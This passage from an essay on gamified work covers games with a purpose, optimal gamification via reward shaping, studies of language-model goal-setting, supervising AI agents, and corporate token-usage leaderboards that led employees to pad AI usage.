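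In the ESP Game, a pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute, so 1.27 million labels took at most about 11,000 hours of play, or 48 minutes per player. At $10 an hour, that comes to about $109,000 of unpaid work, or $8 per player. An evening's entertainment often costs more than that, and the game was free, so it is hard to argue that the average player had a bad deal. People who label images for a living have a better complaint, because they might otherwise have earned the $109,000.

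Defenders also point out that players are free to stop. In a Foldit forum thread, *How AI Cracked the Protein Folding Code and Won a Nobel Prize*, one player noted that people can play and take breaks when they like, whatever their health or family duties, and without job interviews, background checks or group meetings. This is close to the test of terms, which Foldit passes because nobody's income depends on the score. Foldit players lose nothing by stopping, so their choice is real, even though Sicart might object that the feeling of choice disguises the work. That objection is much stronger against Amazon's warehouse games, which Sicart also discusses, because a picker who stops picking loses the job.

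It also matters who gets the results. The Borderlands team published all its puzzles and solutions, and the databank that accepts Foldit's repaired structures names the players who agree to be credited. Google kept its players' labels for its own search engine, which makes the case against it stronger, especially if players did not know what their words were for.

The objection is most serious where people need the money. *Gamified Flow and the Sociotechnical Production of AI* (Khreiche, 2019) described ride-hailing drivers who chase badges and weekly challenges while the app records data that may help to automate their work. The drivers are paid, but Khreiche quotes a reporter turned Lyft driver whose weekly bonuses had fallen from between $100 and $220 to less than half that. Morschheuser and Hamari warned of "replacing income with bells and whistles". A useful check is whether the organisation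 would have paid somebody to do the work without the game. Google could have hired labellers, but nobody was going to hire four million people to line up bacterial genes.

### When players do not know

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy trains at a military school by fighting simulated space battles. He wins the last one by destroying the enemy's home planet, and the adults then tell him the battles were real. The journalist Adam Penenberg used the story in *Play at Work* (2013) as a picture of future jobs. According to GOOD, the idea is that people might one day do all their work by proxy, in simulations that turn mouse clicks into real labour.

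Penenberg's version keeps the remote control and plays down the deception, though the deception matters more in the novel. Ender's battles felt like a game to him because he thought they were one. Ignorance makes the test of experience easy to pass, because if workers do not know they are working, nobody has to make the work itself enjoyable or worry about how pay and responsibility will affect their mood. The cartoon car that moves when a picker takes an item would feel much more like a game to someone who thought the shelves were imaginary.

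The moral question is harder because the player never agreed to the real effects. Ender chose his tactics, but he did not choose to kill anyone, so his victory was hardly an exercise of his moral agency. Most of the blame falls on the adults, who hid the truth because they thought he would otherwise refuse. That is a clear sign that they needed his consent.

The secrets in real games with a purpose have been mild. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked what would happen if people labelled images "without realizing they were doing so", and a player who never learned that the label "dog" had gone into a search engine was hardly wronged. But they also suggested a game in which players would watch security cameras and raise the alarm when they saw a crime. Players who thought the footage was staged would expect a false alarm to lose them a few points, when it might get an innocent person arrested. Players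 who knew it was real would probably be more careful about raising the alarm, but they would also be more anxious, and the game would start to feel like a security guard's job. When work can hurt people, telling players the truth is likely to make them more careful but also to spoil the game.

Telling players about the work hidden in a game seems to deter few of them when the work is harmless. Before starting Borderlands Science, players saw a video explaining how and why the researchers would use their solutions, and nine in ten of those who visited the in-game arcade machine went on to solve at least one real puzzle.

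## Could an AI system design the game?

Human designers built all the games described so far and chose the scoring themselves. In the basketball game for salespeople, somebody had to decide how many more points a deal from a cold call should earn than a deal with a customer who came through the website. Designers usually rely on intuition for such decisions, which can fail badly. *Gamification of Behavior Change* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Habitica, an app that turns a to-do list into a role-playing game. Only 49% of its users thought the rewards were more or less appropriate, and most experienced counterproductive effects.

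The psychologist Falk Lieder has worked for years on a way to calculate how many points each action should earn. *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2016) presented the first version. The method computes pseudo-rewards, such as points, that are added to an action's real consequences so that the action with the best long-term result also brings the highest immediate reward. The AI is a planning algorithm, which works out the best sequence of actions, and the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

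### What a state is worth

People put off many useful activities because they are unpleasant at first and their benefits come later. Lieder and Griffiths attribute this to people giving distant rewards too little weight, and to the difficulty of planning far ahead when the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each step. Their method changes the immediate rewards so that short-sighted choices turn out well, rather than trying to make people more far-sighted.

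The first step is to describe the job as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices. A state, s, describes the situation, such as which tasks the worker has finished. An action takes the worker from s to a new state, s'. The reward, r, is the action's immediate payoff, which is negative if the action mostly takes effort. For every step the worker has to wait, a reward is multiplied by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes one step later is worth 9 now. One can think of γ as the chance that nothing goes wrong during that step.

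The value of a state, V*(s), is the total discounted reward that a worker can expect from that state onwards by always choosing the best action:

V*(s) = the highest r + γV*(s') that any available action offers

Suppose a worker has two tasks to do. Each takes effort that counts as −2, and finishing the second brings a bonus of 20. The worker can also idle, which takes no effort and changes nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The values are easiest to calculate backwards. After task one, the worker can do task two and get 20 − 2 = 18, so that state is worth 18. The start is worth −2 + 0.9 × 18 = 14.2.

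A worker who plans ahead will start at once, because 14.2 is better than 0. A completely short-sighted worker compares the −2 for starting with the 0 for idling, and idles. The choice is the same at every later step, so the worker keeps idling and never gets the bonus.

### Points that leave the best plan alone

The obvious remedy is to give points for starting, but points can also lead people astray. A dieter who earns points for every kilo lost, and loses none for every kilo regained, can collect points for ever by going up and down. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which pseudo-rewards avoid this problem. According to their shaping theorem, pseudo-rewards are certain to leave the best course of action unchanged, whatever the decision problem, only if they have this form:

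points = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Φ (phi) can be any function that gives each state a number. It is like height on a hill, where a walker gains points by climbing and loses them by coming down. The dieter's scheme breaks the rule because it adds points when Φ rises but doesn't subtract them when Φ falls.

Many functions satisfy the theorem, but most would not help a short-sighted worker. Lieder and Griffiths showed that setting Φ equal to V* always helps. In the example, task one then earns 0.9 × 18 − 14.2 = +2.0 points, while idling at the start earns 0.9 × 14.2 − 14.2 = −1.42 because it delays the bonus by one step. With effort included, starting now comes to 0 and idling to −1.42, so even a short-sighted worker begins.

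The points do not change the ranking of the worker's long-term plans, as one can check by adding up the discounted totals.

| Plan | Real rewards | Points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | 14.2 | −14.2 | 0 |
| Idle for one step, then work | 12.78 | −14.2 | −1.42 |
| Never start | 0 | −14.2 | −14.2 |

Every plan collects the same total of points, so the best plan without points is still the best plan with them.

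The total is negative because task two earns 0.9 × 0 − 18 = −18 points. The state after task two is worth 0 because the worker already has the bonus and nothing of value remains. Finishing is still the right choice, since the bonus, the effort and the points add up to 0, while idling at that stage earns −1.8. But few people would enjoy losing 18 points for finishing a project.

*Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) solves this by adding a state between finishing the last task and achieving the goal. After the worker completes both tasks, the bonus arrives automatically as a separate step. In the example, the start is worth 12.4, the state after task one is worth 16 and the state with both tasks done is worth 20. Each task earns 2.0 points, just enough to make up for the effort. The deduction can't discourage anyone because it falls on the automatic step.

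Lieder and Griffiths also pointed out that designers can multiply all the points by the same positive number, or add the same number to each, without changing the best plan. This lets them avoid showing people negative scores, but adding a constant needs care when the job ends. If the worker in the original example gets 2 extra points at every step until both tasks are done, someone who plans ahead gets a total of 3.8 by finishing and 5.8 by idling forever, because finishing stops the extra points. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep giving the extra points after the tasks are done. An app that gives people points for logging in while a project lasts could have the same problem.

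### Flights and stars

Lieder and Griffiths first tested the method on people playing an online flight-planning game. Players moved an aeroplane between six cities, each offering two flights that earned or lost points. After every flight, the round had a one-in-six chance of ending. The flight from Smithsville to Jonesville earned 140 points, but most of the others lost 30 or 70. Only one circuit gained points overall, at 10 a lap, and to follow it players had to choose a flight that lost 70 points over one that lost 30.

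Some players saw the real payoffs on the map. For the rest, the researchers added pseudo-rewards to the payoffs without telling them. They calculated one group's pseudo-rewards from the exact V*, and another's from a rough estimate based on each city's distance from Smithsville. A third group got 50 points for every flight that brought them closer to Smithsville and lost none for flying away. This scheme is plausible but breaks the theorem's rule. The researchers judged everyone by the real payoffs.

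| Points added to the map | Median result per round |
|---|---|
| None | −18.75 |
| 50 for each flight towards Smithsville | −21.25 |
| Based on a rough estimate of V* | −5.00 |
| Based on the exact V* | +5.00 |

Players did no better with the 50-point scheme than with no points, and the scheme tempted them into a reckless shortcut that lost 140 points to earn 140. With practice, these players became less likely to choose correctly at Jonesville, where the shortcut began. The rough estimate of V* helped, which matters because hardly any employer could calculate V* exactly.

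With the exact points, the best flight from every city showed +2 and the alternative showed less. Players no longer had to plan, and their median time per choice fell from 1.72 seconds to 1.14. This is useful in a decision aid but odd in a game. Suits thought a golf ball that homed in on the hole would abolish golf, and always putting the bigger number on the best move does much the same to flight planning. The method borrows points from games but removes some of the challenge that makes games interesting. That is no loss when choosing what to do next was only a nuisance, but it makes a job duller if planning was what made it interesting.

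In a second experiment, the researchers showed the points as stars, which had no cash value but raised a player's level in the game. The payoffs were now in dollars and a tenth of the size. Players without stars lost a median of $0.73 a round. Those who saw stars next to the payoffs lost $0.50, a difference that could be due to chance. When the star count already included the real payoff, players made $0.17, about as good a result as when the researchers built the points into the payoffs themselves.

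The separate stars gave players the same information, but players had to add, say, 3.9 stars to a loss of $3 and compare the result with another sum. An employer who puts points next to tasks and expects staff to weigh them against the effort is asking for the same kind of arithmetic. Players with combined stars also got a tip that they would earn most by always taking the flight with more stars. A plain arrow with the same advice might have worked just as well, but no group in the experiment saw one.

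### Essays and worthless projects

Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues then tried something more like work, offering people $20 to complete five daunting writing assignments within ten days. Anyone who didn't finish all five would get only $3 for each hour's worth of completed work. The 111 people who signed up saw the assignments on a to-do list. For some, each assignment carried a calculated number of points or virtual dollars. Others saw the same number of points on every assignment, or no points.

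With calculated rewards, 85.2% of people finished all five assignments, compared with 56.1% of the others. Equal points did not help: 53.6% of the people who got them finished, compared with 58.6% of those who got no points. Nearly all the benefit came at the first assignment, which about 87% of people with calculated rewards completed, compared with 60% of the others. Of everyone who completed it, 95% finished all five. This is what the two-task example predicts for people who put off starting.

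The 85.2% completion rate combines two groups. Of the 26 people who saw virtual dollars, 24 finished, as did 22 of the 28 who saw points. The difference could be due to chance, or the virtual dollars may have helped by reminding people of the $20 each time they looked at the list. The completion rate for points alone was lower, at 79%, and comes from only 28 people.

The final experiment tested whether the points help people choose between projects. The to-do list now had ten assignments in two projects that took about the same effort, but one project paid $20 and the other $1. One group got points from the algorithm, which gave negative points to tasks in the $1 project. A second group got points based only on how long each task took, as in many real schemes, and a third group got no points.

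Only 11.1% of people with calculated points did any work on the worthless project, compared with 41.9% of those with points for length and 32.6% of those with none. Awarding points for length may have drawn more people to the worthless project, because it made the two projects look equally good. The calculated points were less successful at getting people to finish the valuable project. With them, 42.2% finished it, compared with 37.2% with points for length and 34.9% with none, and these differences could be due to chance.

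A to-do list that tells people what to work on might feel intrusive, so the researchers asked about this in an exit survey. People with calculated points gave the highest median rating for freedom of choice, 6.2, compared with 5.1 for those with no points and 4.9 for those with points for length. They also gave the lowest rating for feeling manipulated. But only 49 people from the three groups answered, 12 of them from the group without points, and neither difference was statistically significant. People who had given up on the assignments may also have been less likely to fill in the survey. The survey found no evidence that the points threatened autonomy, but a sample this small could easily have missed such an effect. The participants had also chosen to take part for a bonus they wanted, unlike employees whose manager introduces a points system.

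### From the laboratory to the to-do list

Real to-do lists are much longer than ten items, and the amount of calculation grows quickly with length. A list of 20 tasks has over a million possible combinations of finished and unfinished tasks, and the algorithm has to compute a value for each one. Stojcheski and colleagues reduced the work by having the algorithm compare whole goals first and then the tasks within each goal. Users enter a value for each goal, a time estimate for each task and any deadlines. The program multiplies the time estimates by 1.39 because people tend to underestimate how long tasks take. It also includes a "slack-off" action with a small positive value, so it can drop a goal that is worth less than the time it would take.

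That version assumed that users could finish every task on time, so it gave the wrong points when they couldn't. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) removed the assumption. Its program also lets users mark steps as essential or optional and give a task value for its own sake. The program matched an exact calculation on a set of test cases and could handle a list of 9 goals with 576 tasks. These tests did not measure whether people using such a list got more done.

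When the group did try its software on people's own goals, the result was discouraging. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked 259 people to enter at least five goals, with milestones, values and time estimates. The app recommended to some participants the goal whose milestone earned the most points per hour, and gave others a random goal from their own list. The rest chose a goal for themselves.

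People rated the app's recommendations as less useful and less interesting than both randomly picked goals and the goals other participants had chosen for themselves. This seems to have happened because the app divided each goal's value by the hours it would take. Suppose someone gives writing a book a value of 100 and expects it to take 2,000 hours, and gives clearing out the garage a value of 5 and expects it to take 10 hours. The book earns 0.05 points an hour and the garage 0.5, so the app recommends the garage. The researchers also suspected that the app's scale, which ran from 1% to 100%, had led people to understate how much more their most important goals mattered.

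People were also less motivated by goals the app recommended. Those who chose their own goal rated their motivation at 8 out of 10 and planned to spend a median of eight hours on it the next week, while those given a recommendation rated theirs at 6.3 and planned two hours. Motivation was just as low for goals picked at random, so bad advice can't be the whole explanation. People seem to have lost interest in a goal from their own list because something else had picked it.

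For their longest trial, which was about drinking water, Lieder and colleagues built a chatbot that estimates the strength of a habit, s, from 0 to 1. Each success moves s a tenth of the way towards 1, and each lapse reduces it by a tenth. A success earns 13 × (1 − s) points, rounded to a whole number. Someone who drank the water on two of the previous seven days starts at 2/7 and earns 9 points for the first success or loses 4 for a lapse. As the habit gets stronger, successes earn fewer points and lapses lose more.

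Over three weeks, people who got these points reported drinking the water on 14.7 of 21 days, compared with 11.6 days both for people who got reminders and praise and for people who got neither. In the two weeks after the points stopped, the groups did not clearly differ, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference. Lieder and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared their formula with a simple scheme that gives the same points for every success, so the trial shows that points can help while people are receiving them, but not that the formula was necessary.

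The closest example in office work is a desktop application described in *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work* (Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues, 2024). The user sets a goal for a period of concentrated work. The application gives negative feedback when the user gets distracted and positive feedback when they return to the task, so it has to monitor what they do on the computer.

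### Can people game the points?

Lieder's group has claimed that points designed in this way "cannot be gamed". That is close to the truth for someone who plans ahead. As the table of plans showed, they collect the same total whatever they do, so the points make no difference to them. This would hold even if the designer had got the values badly wrong, since the theorem allows any Φ.

But the method is meant for people who do not plan ahead and simply follow the points, so it leads them to the best action only if the model of the job is right. The claims handler can close a file carefully in 20 minutes or carelessly in 10. If the model includes whether a file is closed but not whether the decision was correct, both ways of working earn the same points, and a short-sighted handler will rush because it takes less effort. If the model leaves out something important, calculating the points does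 not protect an employer from Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

The proof also depends on the deductions. In the two-task example, the points for the tasks are part of the bonus given early, and they are deducted when the bonus arrives. Stojcheski and colleagues scaled the points in their to-do list to add up to the value of the goals, and users end up with a positive balance. This does no harm in a private to-do list, because a user who ticks off unfinished tasks misleads nobody else. But if a score at work affects rank or the next review, an employee who plans ahead has a reason to tick off a task without doing it, and the theorem no longer rules that out.

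The theory also leaves open whose goals V* represents. In the writing experiments, the participants wanted the $20. In the to-do list software, users enter the values themselves. An employer would probably enter its own. Suppose the claims handler earns a flat wage and gains nothing by closing one more file, but the firm bases her points on what each closed file is worth to it. The points won't change how she works if she plans ahead and doesn't care about them for their own sake, but they will steer her towards the firm's goals if she is short-sighted.

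So the same equation can help people overcome procrastination or help a firm exploit their short-sightedness. The second use is not always sinister, since the firm pays the handler to close files. But the experiments are evidence only for the first use, because no participant worked towards someone else's goal with nothing to gain from it.

It is also unclear when anyone would need the method. Software that has V* can identify the best action in every state, so the computer that calculated the points in the flight game could have flown the plane. Optimal gamification is useful when software can evaluate an activity but can't do it. Drinking water is a safe example. Writing a short essay was a good one when the group ran its experiments, but language models now write essays in seconds. As AI gets better at evaluating work, it also gets better at doing it, so the range of jobs where a person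 needs the points may shrink.

### Goals and feedback from language models

In the jobs that are left, current AI could solve some of the method's practical problems. Lieder's group had to ask users for the value and length of every task. A language model could estimate these from a person's emails, files and past projects, if the employer were willing to collect that much data. This would fit Rao's argument that machine learning makes it easier to turn work into a game. Rough estimates helped in the flight game, so the model's would not have to be perfect, but a short-sighted worker would follow its mistakes as readily as its good advice.

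AI can also adjust difficulty to each person, even without a language model. Lieder and colleagues describe WalkIT, a text-message programme that measures people's walking through their phones and uses an algorithm to adapt each person's daily goals. People get points they can convert into money. Studies of WalkIT found that immediate rewards for walking worked better than delayed rewards that did not depend on walking. Walking is an easy case because an algorithm can set a goal of any number of steps, whereas an insurer's software can only choose among the claims that have come in.

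Language models have a clearer advantage in writing. They can turn a vague wish into a specific goal with a deadline, and goal-setting theory recommends specific goals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of help works. In the study, 543 people used one of five chatbots to set goals ranging from getting a promotion to running a marathon. The simplest chatbot asked two fixed questions, and another guided people step by step from a script. The other three added suggestions from a language model, feedback from the model on what people had written, or both.

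The step-by-step guidance and the feedback led people to write better goals and action plans. The feedback, for instance, pointed out missing details and asked people to add them. The suggestions had no effect on the main measures of the goals. None of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more determined to act. Schimpf and colleagues asked about intentions but did not check what people did later, so a better plan may still have helped some of them.

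A second trial did follow participants up, and it tested a stronger form of help, with the model writing the goals. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, asked 470 Americans to write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves. The other half had to type out, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written based on their reflections.

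The model's goals averaged 4.69 on a five-point scale for being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, compared with 3.70 for people's own goals. Human raters who checked a sample found a similar gap. But people felt much less ownership of the model's goals (4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for their own) and were less committed to them. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those given the model's goals. People given the model's goals also remembered them less accurately, although those goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

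Chi and colleagues concluded that the sense of ownership explains the difference, because it statistically accounted for most of the gap in commitment, while goal quality accounted for none. This is plausible but uncertain, since people rated their ownership and their commitment in the same session. People with little confidence in their abilities are probably the most likely to ask an AI system for help, and their loss of ownership was about 55% larger than that of people with a lot of confidence.

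The study was a harsh test of AI-written goals, because participants could not edit them. Most people who use a chatbot to set goals would edit the result or ask for another. The goals were also personal, whereas at work somebody else often sets the goal. An AI system that gave reasons for its goals might do less harm, since assigned goals worked much better in Latham and Erez's experiments when they came with reasons. Chi and colleagues did not test this.

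The two trials suggest that a firm should have the AI system comment on a goal the employee has written. Even then, the benefit may not come from AI. Chi and colleagues describe another trial by Schimpf's team, in which people with an AI career coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support. The coach did no better than a written questionnaire that asked people to reflect on the same things, though it added a feeling of being accountable to someone.

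### Supervising agents as a video game

AI may make work more like a game without anyone designing it to be one. In Strange Loop Canon's *The future of work is playing a videogame*, Rohit Krishnan describes how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help, gradually took over parts of three computer screens. Krishnan used them to write reports, analyse documents and find the date of a house purchase. The agents still needed somebody to answer their questions, notice their mistakes and get them unstuck.

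Krishnan expects most office workers to become managers of fleets of AI agents, though from the outside they will look like individual contributors. To find out how that might feel, Krishnan built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing, how it is performing against its targets and whether it needs attention. Controls at the top speed up or slow down different parts of the organisation. Krishnan found this kind of work closer to a video game than to an ordinary job. One reader commented that the future was StarCraft, a real-time game in which a player commands many units and has to keep switching between them. Programmers already work in a similar way, often running several coding agents in parallel.

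The supervisor's job resembles a game more closely than most of the gamified jobs in the trials did. The work itself consists of watching a changing situation, deciding where to step in and seeing what happens, rather than doing a dull task with points added. The supervisor also has much more control over the pace and method than a warehouse picker. The job would probably score well for variety and autonomy on Hackman and Oldham's scale. An observer might well mistake it for a game, so it comes close to passing the test of activity.

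On Suits's account, supervising AI agents is still not a game, because players accept obstacles for the sake of the activity those obstacles make possible. A supervisor who has to correct an invoice that an agent misread would be glad if such errors stopped, whereas a StarCraft player would not want a program that won every battle automatically.

Krishnan's account also gives reasons to doubt that the work would feel like play. The work demands "constant vigilance", and Krishnan mentions the strain of divided attention and of always being on. A StarCraft match ends, and the opponent is usually of similar skill, but the agents' questions keep coming and may be trivial for an hour and then impossible. Many engineers already dislike being promoted from writing code to managing people, and this work would move nearly everyone into a similar role. Krishnan offers a personal experience and a mock-up,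 not a study of people who do the job all day, so it is unclear how many would enjoy it.

Supervising AI agents would also be less secure than playing a game. Krishnan expects every job to be temporary, because a firm can automate the work as soon as an agent has learned to do it. A supervisor who teaches the agents well may therefore be out of work sooner, while a StarCraft player who gets very good can keep playing.

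## What happens when workers chase the score instead of doing the job?

Several firms that wanted their staff to use AI agents tracked that use by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and some ranked employees by the total. Soon people were running agents on tasks nobody needed. Engineers call this "tokenmaxxing", and it is a recent example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

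### How a good measure goes bad

A proxy is something easy to count that usually rises along with the thing that matters. Token counts were a reasonable proxy for useful AI work while nobody cared about them, because people used tokens only when they wanted something done.

Suppose one engineer gives an agent 30 useful tasks a month and a colleague gives it 10, and each task takes two million tokens. Their token counts are 60 million and 20 million, which ranks them correctly by useful work. Then their manager posts the counts on a leaderboard. The colleague leaves an agent rewriting old code overnight, which uses another 100 million tokens. The colleague's count is now 120 million, twice the first engineer's, even though the colleague did a third as much useful work.

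Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks predicts some of this, but it assumes the worker's time is limited, as it was for the claims handler, who had to do her job worse to close more files. An engineer can pad a token count in almost no time because the agent does the padding, so the main limit is how much computing the employer will pay for.

### Meta's Claudeonomics

A single Meta employee built the best-known leaderboard and named it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In 30 days they used over 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, which averages more than 100,000 tokens a second, so agents must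 have processed nearly all of them without anyone reading along. At the lowest price Munis found for the Claude model of the time, the top user's tokens could have cost Meta $1.4 million.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that the month's usage would have cost $900 million at list prices, though Meta probably paid far less. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that colleagues were running agents for little or no result and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. Accounts from a few anonymous engineers don't establish how much of the 60 trillion tokens was waste. One of the engineers suspected that high usage was the real aim, because records of people working with agents could help train Meta's next coding model. If so, the score served its purpose better than it seemed to, although agents doing pointless tasks would make poor training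 data.

Claudeonomics went offline two days after the news site The Information reported on it in April 2026. A notice on the dashboard gave the sharing of its data outside the company as the reason. Meta told Fortune that the employee had chosen to remove it, while Gergely wrote that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media.

Claudeonomics might have stayed a harmless joke if AI use had not mattered elsewhere at Meta. But the company had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January it changed its reviews to offer the best performers much larger bonuses. In July, 26 employees selected for layoffs sued Meta, claiming that it had used token dashboards, among other data, to decide who would go (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). This would count against people on medical or parental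 leave, who cannot run up tokens while away. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions. Even if the claim is false, employees could not have known that in the spring, and using a few million extra tokens was an easy precaution.

### Padding out of fear

A Microsoft engineer who spoke to Gergely was new to the company and worried about job security. The engineer wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to top any ranking. So the engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, had the agent prototype features that nobody was going to build, and used it for jobs that were faster by hand.

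The engineer knew the extra tokens were worthless. Workers can chase a score even if they despise it, so Goodhart's law does not require value capture, C. Thi Nguyen's term for when a simple score replaces a person's own richer values.

According to Gergely, a widget at Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend on coding tools, at one point $100 a month on one tool and $70 on another, and a website let them look up any colleague's total. Many engineers worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. They can't all be above average, so the average will keep rising as they try. If everyone starts at $170 and aims for 10% above last month's average, each will be spending over $500 a month after a year without getting any more work done. Roy's machinists had agreed among themselves to hold their output down, but the Salesforce engineers had no such agreement and were spending the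 firm's money.

### Amazon's KiroRank

Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Amazon also aimed for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were running the tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in their performance reviews, according to Roytburg, but several told the newspaper they worried managers were watching it anyway.

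They had some reason to worry. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Managers who have seen a number can remember it even if the company keeps it out of formal reviews.

Amazon closed KiroRank the same month. In its announcement, the company said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools, though employees suspected that cheating and cost had more to do with the closure. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI for its own sake. A spokesperson told reporters that employees had built KiroRank as a trial and that the company had never formally approved it. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* cites a worker who said that many comments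 under the announcement asked for it back. So KiroRank may have come closer to passing the test of experience than Mollick and Rothbard's basketball game did for its reluctant players, while helping the company's work less.

Token counts still mattered at Amazon after the ranking ended. In October, the company published new guidance for its software engineers, with an introduction by Terk Terkowitz, a vice president. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as calling token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" and warning that treating them as targets would raise costs. But Terkowitz also wrote that measures of AI use still "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that engineers could reasonably consider them when thinking about their careers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) points out that the guidance leaves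 unclear whether these measures count in formal reviews or promotions.

Managers are supposed to find out why the lightest users are not using AI effectively and check whether the heaviest users are delivering more. The check on heavy users will catch padding only if managers can independently judge what a team delivers. Counting code changes is not enough, because an agent can produce those too. Amazon's evidence of a correlation has a similar weakness, because it rests partly on "output metrics" that the company regards as flawed.

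Two other changes look more useful. Amazon now also tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code, so a pointless overnight run should not count, although somebody has to decide which code is useful. Engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work are supposed to document why and tell their manager. Terkowitz called this "a finding, not a failing". If managers treat it that way, people with low counts will have less reason to pad them.

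### Uber's budget

Uber ranked its teams by their total use of AI tools and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, said it was hard to connect the extra use with more useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet."

The ranking probably caused only part of the budget overrun. As Willison (2026) points out, Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become. The company has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool.

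Uber also looked for savings. It reports that requests to its agents rose 9.4-fold from February while total spending roughly levelled off, which implies that the average request became almost 90% cheaper. Its engineers split spending into factors, such as sessions per user, tokens per request and the price of a token, and tried to reduce each one separately. They chose models by their benchmark results rather than using one default for everything, and built a dashboard that flags wasted spending. The company's old score, a ranking by tokens, would have penalised teams for using fewer tokens per request, which was one of the savings it wanted.

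### Do leaderboards get people to try new tools?

The best argument for these rankings is that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Gil Luria, an analyst, made this point even though he told Roytburg that Amazon's situation did not sound healthy. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

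The best example is Shopify's ranking of AI use, which Gergely thinks worked. Shopify built it in 2025, when many developers were still only experimenting with AI tools. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the heaviest users to find out what they were building, so anyone padding the count risked having to explain it to him. If someone's spending jumped within a day, the system could cut off their access until they confirmed the increase was deliberate. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage people from competing on it.

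A beginner who plays with a new tool learns something even if the results are thrown away. Until people know how to use the tool, chasing tokens is therefore almost the same as doing what the firm wants, much as chasing points in KPMG's training game meant learning about KPMG. A ranking that ended on a date announced in advance might bring most of the benefit with little of the waste.

There is little evidence that heavy AI use is worth the cost. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* noted that nobody had published hard numbers to support claims that it is, and compared ranking workers by token consumption to judging truck drivers by how much fuel they burn. Vendors have since offered some figures. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, reports data from the software company Jellyfish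 in which the heaviest AI users were twice as productive but consumed ten times the resources.

That could still be a bargain. Suppose an ordinary developer costs S in salary and T in tokens, and a heavy user costs S + 10T and does twice the work. Each unit of the heavy user's work is cheaper if

(S + 10T) ÷ 2 < S + T, which means T < S ÷ 8

At a salary of $200,000, heavy use pays off if an ordinary developer's tokens cost less than $25,000 a year. Salesforce's minimum of $170 a month is about $2,000 a year, so by this calculation heavy use is easily worth the money.

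But Jellyfish compared people who already used AI a lot with people who did not. Good engineers may find more uses for it, in which case pushing everyone else up the ranking would raise the bill without doubling anybody's output. The same article reports that another company, Faros AI, found that programmers' productivity and the number of errors in their code rose together. Neither vendor tested a leaderboard, which a firm could do fairly easily by introducing one in randomly chosen teams and comparing their finished work with everyone else's.

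### Points for drone strikes in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces run a points scheme, the Army of Drones Bonus programme or ePoints, that has far higher stakes and a score that measures the job much more closely. Units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or seriously wound and each piece of equipment they destroy. They spend the points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in Brave1, an online government market. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency that designed the scheme, told The Washington Post (*Ukraine turns war into a video game*, 2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive."

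A unit must submit at least two videos to support each claim, such as one from the attacking drone and one from a surveillance drone. The government keeps the point values secret, but Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, wrote in 2025 that killing an infantryman was worth 12 points. The National Guard's 1.7 million points were worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). At that rate, about $115 a point, killing one infantryman earns a unit roughly $1,400 worth of equipment.

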